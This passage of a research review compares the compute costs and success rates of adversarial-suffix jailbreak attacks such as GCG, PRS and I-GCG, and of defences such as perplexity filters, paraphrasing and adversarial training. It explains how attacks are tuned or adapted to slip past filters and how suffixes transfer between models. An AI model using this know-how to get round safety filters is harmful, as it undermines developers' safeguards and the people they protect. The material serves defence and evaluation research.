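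Tuning the settings of plain GCG lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The 2023 algorithm then matched TAO-Attack and came within 0.03 of the best method with published settings. An automatic search over GCG's settings can therefore match most of the apparent progress on this task since 2023.

Tuned GCG didn't overtake every newer method, because tuning helped some of those too. I-GCG fell to 2.51 and MAC to about 2.7. I-GCG led GCG by 1.0 with published settings and still led by 0.75 when both were tuned. But TAO-Attack rose slightly to 3.46 and lost its lead over GCG.

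The tuning search used only Qwen, so a rise in a method's average after tuning may come from Qwen alone. The next table therefore shows Qwen separately from the average of the other four models. It includes AttnGCG, a version of GCG that also rewards suffixes that draw more of the model's attention.

| Method | Qwen, published settings | Qwen, tuned | Other four, published settings | Other four, tuned |
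|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| I-GCG, complete | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| I-GCG, gradient scaling only | 4.05 | 2.47 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| AttnGCG | 6.11 | 5.91 | 3.17 | 3.12 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |

GCG's tuned settings reduced its loss on all four models that the search never used, so they are better for this task in general. ADC's tuned settings suited only Qwen, where its loss fell by 3.4. Its average loss on the other models rose by 2.8.

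The search also overfitted to the strings it used. The best I-GCG trial reached a loss of 1.41 during tuning, but the method's loss on new strings for the same model was 2.24. A developer who reports the best of 100 trials without testing on new strings would overstate the strength of the attack.

The paper doesn't give the tuned values of B and k for GCG, which would be the most useful result for deciding how many candidates to test. Without them, we can't tell whether the improvement came from smaller batches and more steps, a different shortlist, or both. At this budget, B has little effect on the total number of tests, so tuning it mainly changes how often GCG can move to a new suffix.

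Probe sampling tests far fewer candidates per step on the target model and takes more steps, but it gained only 0.33 over GCG with published settings, compared with 1.17 for tuning. If smaller batches alone explained the gain from tuning, probe sampling should probably have gained more. This evidence is indirect and weak, because GPT-2 may be a poor filter for random strings. The researchers did not tune probe sampling because they would also have had to search over draft models, so it is unknown how a tuned version would compare with tuned GCG.

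Tuning also takes compute that the budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs doesn't include. If each trial attacked five strings with the full budget, 100 trials would take as much compute as 500 attacks. That is acceptable if the settings work on many models, as GCG's did, but not if an attacker has to tune them again for each model.

### How far the ranking applies to real attacks

A lower loss on random strings doesn't necessarily mean a higher ASR on harmful requests, where any compliant answer counts. The researchers respond that random strings isolate search quality. They also report that attack algorithms their AI agents developed on random strings achieved high success rates on a prompt-injection task. This supports the claim that progress on random strings can carry over, but it doesn't establish that the 33 methods would keep the same ranking on other tasks.

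Removing the safety-specific parts hurt some methods more than others. Most of TAO-Attack's gain on Llama-2 came from a loss that penalises refusals, but the comparison kept only its candidate ranking. Its score of 3.26 is therefore better evidence about candidate choice than its original 100% ASR. The researchers caution that a method with a poor score here isn't necessarily weak, since it may depend on parts that have no use on this task.

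The budget may also suit some published settings better than others. It allows about 555 steps for GCG, close to the standard 500. By the same arithmetic, ADC with its usual 16 searches gets about 4,500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, close to its published limit of 5,000. A single PGD search could take about 71,000 steps, compared with roughly 1,700 in the one-minute test by Geisler and colleagues. Step sizes and restart rules chosen for shorter runs may waste many of those steps. The researchers say they set budgets so that earlier methods could achieve meaningful results, and the tuning experiment removes this concern for the methods it covers.

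The FLOP count doesn't subtract the computation a KV cache would save, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the prompt contains no request and so there is little text before the suffix to reuse. On real requests, the omission would matter more, though it would affect most methods in similar proportion, since they leave the request unchanged in front of the suffix. It would favour attacks that insert tokens before or inside the request, because these can reuse less computation.

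### Counting FLOPs under a fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues kept the harmful requests and the safety-specific parts, and got nearly the opposite result for random search. They plotted ASR against total FLOPs for five attacks on ten models, using 300 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge. Every attack except BEAST kept its own stopping rule, so the attacks didn't all use the same total compute, but the curves show each attack's ASR at a given amount of compute.

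They also limited how unusual a prompt could be, as measured by its perplexity. They calculated perplexity from counts of how often each pair of tokens occurs together in about a trillion tokens of text. Their filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens is too unusual. The threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary text but blocks nearly all suffixes from unmodified GCG, so they adapted each attack to the filter. The adapted version of GCG draws only replacements that pass. Checking a replacement means looking up counts in a table, so GCG can discard unsuitable candidates without running the target model on them.

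The limit had little effect on the adapted attacks. GCG's average ASR fell from 28% without the filter to 24% with it. BEAST, which already produces fairly natural text, stayed at 10%, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, stayed at 13%. GCG still did better than both, so its success doesn't depend on the rarest token combinations.

PRS, an attack that combines random search with a hand-written prompt template, did far better than all of them, with a success rate of 89% without the filter and 82% with it. On Llama-3.2-1B without the filter, PRS succeeded on 95% of the requests and GCG on 1%. PRS also needed little compute, with a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on Llama-2-7B. By comparison, 500 steps of standard GCG on HarmBench requests would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs if every token is counted.

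*Claudini* tested PRS without its template, prepared starting suffixes or judge, and made it optimise the whole target string instead of the first token. Under these conditions, PRS ended with a higher loss than GCG. Panfilov and Jonas Geiping worked on both studies, so a difference in how the two teams count FLOPs is unlikely to explain the different results. More probably, PRS succeeds with its template mainly because the template leaves the random search with an easy task. A developer who wants to find out quickly whether a model is vulnerable should therefore include PRS, but its success is weak evidence of how many candidates a search without a template needs to test.

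Boreiko and colleagues also show how a limited compute budget can hide a vulnerability. In a test on 50 requests, the adapted PRS attack reached an ASR of 62% against both their filter and one that measures perplexity with Llama-2 itself. The median attack took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against their filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the Llama-2 filter, which has to run a language model to check each candidate. With a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the Llama-2 filter would have looked much more effective, although an attacker with a larger budget could get past it just as often as the other.

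### Searching for a better prompt or sampling more answers

All of these comparisons spend the budget on finding a suffix. A model that samples its answers at random can refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, so an attacker can also use compute to generate more answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat the two as competing uses of one budget:

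compute for all optimisation steps + compute for all sampled answers ≤ total budget

The attacker chooses how many optimisation steps to run and how many answers to sample after each. Standard GCG runs hundreds of steps and samples one answer at the end. Beyer and colleagues calculate that sampling this answer takes less than 0.01% of the attack's FLOPs. Best-of-N is at the opposite extreme and does no optimisation.

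If the request is in a KV cache, each candidate test processes about 113 tokens at HarmBench's average lengths, so the 512 tests in one GCG step process about 58,000. Sampling a 256-token answer takes as many FLOPs as processing 256 tokens, if the prompt is cached too. By this rough calculation, one GCG step takes as much compute as sampling more than 200 answers. If a suffix produces a harmful answer only 2% of the time, 100 samples have an 87% chance of including at least one.

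To measure the trade-off, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, BEAST, PAIR and two other attacks in their usual form and saved every intermediate prompt. They sampled many answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens moderately random. From these answers, they could calculate what any division of the budget would have achieved. They used 100 HarmBench requests and four models, two of which had extra protection against attacks. Their FLOP counts account for caching.

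At equal FLOPs, sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 points. In other cases, it reached the same ASR with up to 100 times less compute. The comparison covered three schedules, which sampled only from the final prompt, evenly throughout the attack, or within a block of late steps. All three greatly improved on a single answer, so the exact timing seems to matter less than sampling at all.

They explain the gains by tracking how the harmfulness of the answers changes during an attack. Many common optimisation methods had little effect on harmfulness, even though they were designed to make a compliant opening more likely. If this is right, much of the compute that GCG uses to test candidates lowers the loss without making harmful answers much more common. This is also a reason to be cautious about ranking attacks on harmful requests by final loss.

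Part of the gain comes from a different definition of success. Attacks usually count as successful if the model's most likely answer is harmful, while Beyer and colleagues count an attack as successful if any sampled answer is. Their definition suits a model that millions of people use, where rare failures will occur. It is less suited to a system that always gives its most likely answer, and an attack that meets it hasn't necessarily produced a reliable prompt.

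Sampling also makes the judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 harmless answers as a success. Errors on similar answers are probably correlated, so the real chance would be lower. Beyer and colleagues chose the StrongREJECT judge because it was designed to have few false positives, but HarmBench's judge wrongly labelled 4% of the harmless answers as harmful when Boreiko and colleagues compared it with human labels on 2,000 answers. A test with many samples therefore needs human checks on the answers that decide the result.

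As a proof of concept, Beyer and colleagues also propose an objective without a target string. It maximizes the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, so that repeated sampling gives a wide range of answers. Such an objective could also reduce the compute needed to test candidates, because the model would not have to process a target string for each one. With HarmBench's average lengths and a cached request, the model would process little more than the 20 suffix tokens per test, instead of about 113 tokens.

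The study kept the attacks' own settings, including the batch size, so it compares only more steps with more samples. In GCG, cutting the batch size B from 512 to 256 would free enough compute at every step to sample more than 100 answers. It is an open question whether those samples would yield more harmful answers than the 256 candidate tests they would replace.

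## What the cost has meant for testing and training defences

Developers also spend compute on testing candidate tokens, both when they test a defence and when they train a model against attacks. The compute required has influenced which defences researchers tried, how hard they tested them and which attacks they trained against.

### The first defences

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. An image attack can succeed after one to five gradient computations. Their GCG attack ran for 500 steps, each with 512 candidate evaluations and one gradient computation on each of two models, for a total of 513,000 model evaluations. They therefore proposed that experiments limit an attacker's compute instead of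 how far the attacker may change the input. On this view, a defence has some value even if it only makes the search much longer.

The simplest defence from Jain and colleagues rejects any prompt whose perplexity is higher than that of every request in AdvBench. On five models, it caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts. It also rejected 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked short windows of text separately. Jain and colleagues then adapted GCG to the defence by adding perplexity to its loss. At the highest perplexity weight that still let the attack work, nearly all suffixes got past the basic filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. They attributed this to the weakness of the available text optimisers and left open whether stronger ones would appear.

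Later attacks performed better against such filters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found that, on a random sample of inputs, BEAST bypassed a perplexity filter they had built. GCG also remained almost as effective under a filter once Boreiko and colleagues had adapted it to discard unsuitable replacements before testing them. The filter may therefore have looked strong in 2023 largely because of how the search handled the constraint. The comparison isn't exact, because Boreiko and colleagues used a less strict filter.

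Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model saw it. On Vicuna-7B, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix, but it also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%. The defence failed when the attacker knew the paraphraser's weights. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, GCG found a prompt that made the paraphraser return ten chosen adversarial tokens exactly.

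Splitting words into unusual tokens was less effective, lowering the attack success rate on Vicuna only to 52%. That figure may overstate the defence's effectiveness, because no search was run against the random splitting. Such a search would have to test each candidate under several splits, which multiplies the computation required.

Jain and colleagues considered adversarial training against GCG computationally infeasible, since one attack could take hours on several GPUs, so they trained on harmful prompts written by people. When they further trained an existing instruction-following model this way, its robustness to those prompts did not carry over to GCG, whose ASR was 95%, compared with 96% before.

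### Training on five GCG steps at a time

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that uses GCG in training. R2D2 avoids running a full attack for every example by keeping its suffixes from one training iteration to the next.

1. The program maintains a pool of 180 requests with suffixes and picks 8 of them at each iteration.
2. GCG runs 5 steps on each, continuing from the suffix that the last visit left behind.
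3. The model trains to answer these prompts with a fixed refusal and to give the target string a lower probability. Ordinary conversations in the same update help to keep it useful.
4. Every 50 iterations, the program resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

Over 500 iterations, this adds up to 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as in 40 standard attacks. Attacking all 4,000 examples from scratch would take 2 million steps, or about 1,300 GPU-hours at the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues report. Their whole training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The drawback is that each suffix gets only about 40 steps on average before the program resets it or training ends, and the model keeps changing in the meantime.

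They applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B and compared the result with Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model but no safety training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench's full set of text requests, with Llama-2-7B-Chat for reference. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
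| PEZ | 62.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Request with no attack | 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

Short, interrupted GCG runs in training therefore gave strong protection against full GCG runs in testing, but little against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's. In the last row, plain requests succeeded more often on the R2D2 model than requests with a GCG suffix, so the suffix made the model more likely to refuse. This suggests that the model learned partly to recognise garbled text, and not only harmful requests, which may explain the weak protection against PAIR and TAP.

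The same results show how a weak search can mislead a developer choosing between defences. Llama-2 looks slightly more robust than R2D2 when tested only with PEZ, but GCG succeeds about six times as often against Llama-2 as against R2D2.

GCG was too weak to show what token searches could do to R2D2. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, GCG's attack success rate was 0%, and its loss stayed high throughout the standard search budget. ADC+, which starts from mixtures of tokens, later succeeded against R2D2 on about a quarter of requests, with a lower compute limit than GCG's. A developer who tested only with GCG could have wrongly concluded that no working suffix existed.

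### Training on small changes to embeddings

An attack used only for training doesn't have to produce text that anyone could type. In 2023, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, pointed out that anyone who has a model's weights can attack its embeddings directly, and that such attacks were considerably more powerful than attacks on tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used them to train models. Their attack adds a vector δ to each token embedding of the request and improves these vectors over ten steps:

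δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(y | x + δ))

Here x is the request's embeddings, y is the harmful target string and α is the step size. The program keeps each vector shorter than a limit of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The result doesn't have to match any token, so there are no candidates to test.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried two training methods with this attack. CAT mixes the attacked requests with ordinary conversations, much as R2D2 does. CAPO leaves out the conversations and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

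CAT and CAPO each take 20 passes through the model to attack one example, compared with 2,570 for the five GCG steps in R2D2. Over the whole training run, the reported reduction in passes is 299-fold for CAPO, and the pass counts imply a 708-fold reduction for CAT. Both figures assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 iterations, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500, the reductions are about 75-fold and 177-fold. In measured time, one model update took 3.2 seconds with either new method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. At that speed, 500 R2D2 updates would take 218 GPU-hours, well above the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues needed, so the measured gap is probably also too wide.

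The savings would matter little if the protection worked only against embedding attacks, so Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 HarmBench requests. CAT raised the average robustness of every model they trained with it. Training Gemma with CAPO's loss but without the embedding attack did not make it more robust, which is good evidence that the attack was responsible for the gain. PAIR still had a high success rate against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Against Zephyr, it succeeded on 4 of the 40 requests (10%) after CAT and 16 (40%) after R2D2.

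None of the three attacks succeeded on Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, but with 40 requests, a true ASR of up to about 7% could also produce no successes. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 because attacks such as GCG take so much compute. Their method removed that compute from training, but testing still required it, which limited how precisely they could measure the result.

They also suggest using embedding attacks to estimate robustness to GCG, because the two attacks' losses had a correlation of 0.99 across trained versions of Gemma. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was calculated from only four models. Those models were also trained in the same way, so the correlation doesn't show that embedding attacks would rank different kinds of defence correctly.

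Both R2D2 and their own models also had a weakness unrelated to the search. The training requests were mostly blunt commands, so the models learned to refuse that style. They would turn down a harmless command yet answer a harmful request phrased as a polite question. R2D2 refused harmless commands much more often than CAT did. A test that uses only requests in the style of the training data will therefore overstate robustness, no matter how many candidates the attack tests.

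Xhonneux and colleagues also cut the attack from ten steps to one. Robustness improved about as much as with ten steps, but usefulness fell slightly more.

### Mixed attacks and shorter suffixes

Discrete attacks still take so much compute that *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this as its reason for training on embeddings instead. Several studies have examined how reliable this substitute is.

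*MixAT* (2025) trains models against both embedding attacks and token attacks. It reports that this makes them significantly more robust, and that models trained on either kind alone generalise less well. If so, training against embedding attacks protects only partly against token attacks. Including token attacks need not add much training time, since *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

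Swapping a token changes its embedding by a large amount, so it isn't obvious why training on small changes to embeddings should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for linear transformers, a simplified model. It derives a bound on the harm that attacks on the original input can do, and the bound gets tighter as the changes allowed in training get larger. Xhonneux and colleagues had found the same pattern in Gemma, where larger changes made the model more robust but less useful.

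Developers could also train on real tokens but use shorter suffixes. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Fu and colleagues showed in 2025, in theory and experiments, that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes quadratically longer. Training on 5 tokens might then protect against attacks with about 25, depending on the constants involved. A shorter suffix barely reduces the computation needed for a single test. At HarmBench's average lengths with a cached request, going from 20 tokens to 5 shortens each test by 13%, from about 113 tokens to 98. Most of the reduction in computation would have to come from shorter searches, because the attack has fewer positions to fill.

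### Spreading the cost of one suffix

A tester can also optimise one suffix and use it on many requests. The search then takes more compute, because every candidate needs a forward pass for each request the suffix is optimised on. Optimising a suffix on 25 requests takes about as much compute as 25 separate attacks. If the tester then uses it on 388 more, as Zou and colleagues did, the compute per new request is about a fifteenth of that for a separate attack.

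The loss in strength depends on the model. In the tests by Mazeika and colleagues, optimising one suffix for several requests lowered GCG's ASR from 65.5% to 61.5% on Vicuna-7B, from 32.5% to 21.2% on Llama-2-7B, and from 37.5% to 10.8% on Llama-2-70B. Reuse therefore weakened the test more on the two Llama-2 models, which were already harder to attack than Vicuna-7B.

Suffixes are even less reliable when used on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimised 20-token suffixes with 512 candidates per step and a shortlist of 256, and ran each search for up to 24 hours. They used the model Llama-Guard to judge the answers, and subtracted the ASR of the same requests without a suffix from the ASR with one.

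They began with three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. The suffixes sometimes worked on models that had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example answers. On six models trained on human or automated preferences between answers (two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families), the average gain was close to zero. Suffixes from BEAST and AutoDAN transferred just as poorly.

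Attacking these six models directly didn't solve the problem. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat and vice versa. On the 13B model, even suffixes optimised on that model raised the ASR by only 4 points on average. Meade and colleagues don't think the 2023 results were wrong. When they repeated part of the original experiment with its own judge and 500 steps, they got similar rates on the models that both studies covered. The earlier study had simply reported no transfer results for Llama-2. For a developer, this means that failed suffixes from another model are very weak evidence of robustness. (The probe-sampling experiments showed a smaller effect, in which overly heavy pruning reduced transfer.)

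The position of a reused suffix also affects how often it succeeds. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised adversarial text to go either before or after the request, then tried each text in both positions. They used 100 AdvBench requests and five 7-billion-parameter models, but their main text doesn't state the number of steps or candidates. On Qwen2.5-7B, text optimised to go before the request had an ASR of 60%, compared with 45% for text optimised to go after it. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded against Vicuna on 24% of requests, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Moving a finished suffix needs no new search, so few ways of strengthening a test take less compute.

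Part of that rise may have little to do with optimisation. Prefixes produced by other models succeeded on about half the requests with Vicuna, whichever model they came from. Perhaps almost any garbled text before a request confuses Vicuna, and a control with random tokens would settle this. On Llama-2, text from the other four models succeeded on at most 1% of requests, whether placed before or after the request, which is consistent with the results of Meade and colleagues.

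### How success grows with compute and model size

A single attack success rate (ASR) describes a defence at only one attack budget. Howe and colleagues measured how the ASR changes with the budget, mainly on classifiers, where no judge is needed to decide whether an attack succeeded. They built the classifiers from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their GCG attack optimised 10 tokens and tested 128 candidates per step. In the main tests on adversarially trained models, it ran for up to 128 steps and so tested at most about 16,000 candidates, 6% of the standard 256,000.

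The ASR rose smoothly with compute, both before and after adversarial training. They describe this with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

C is the attack compute, and a and b depend on the model and the task. If a were 1, ten times the compute would raise an ASR of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. A low ASR after a short search can therefore keep rising as the search continues. On a spam-detection task, a little adversarial training reduced the ASR against Pythia models from 50% to under 10% at one fixed attack budget, but attackers with larger budgets still did better.

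Model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, GCG had a median ASR of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

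Attackers had the advantage over adversarially trained models at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. Each time the defender doubled the training compute on the spam task, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep the attack success rate at 2%. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacks might eventually take more compute than defence, though this extrapolates from classifiers trained against GCG. Howe and colleagues note that using more efficient attacks during training, such as attacks on embeddings, could help the defender.

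They also tested whether protection carries over between weak and strong attacks. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, the weaker attack in these tests. Training against RandomToken, which only tries random suffixes, gave much less protection against GCG. GCG's ASR on small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

Even after training against GCG, no model was reliably protected when the adversarial text was moved to the start of the prompt, although large models kept most of their protection when it appeared 90% of the way through. Howe and colleagues tested the start position with only one random seed because the attack needed much more computation there, as a KV cache saves little when the adversarial text comes first.
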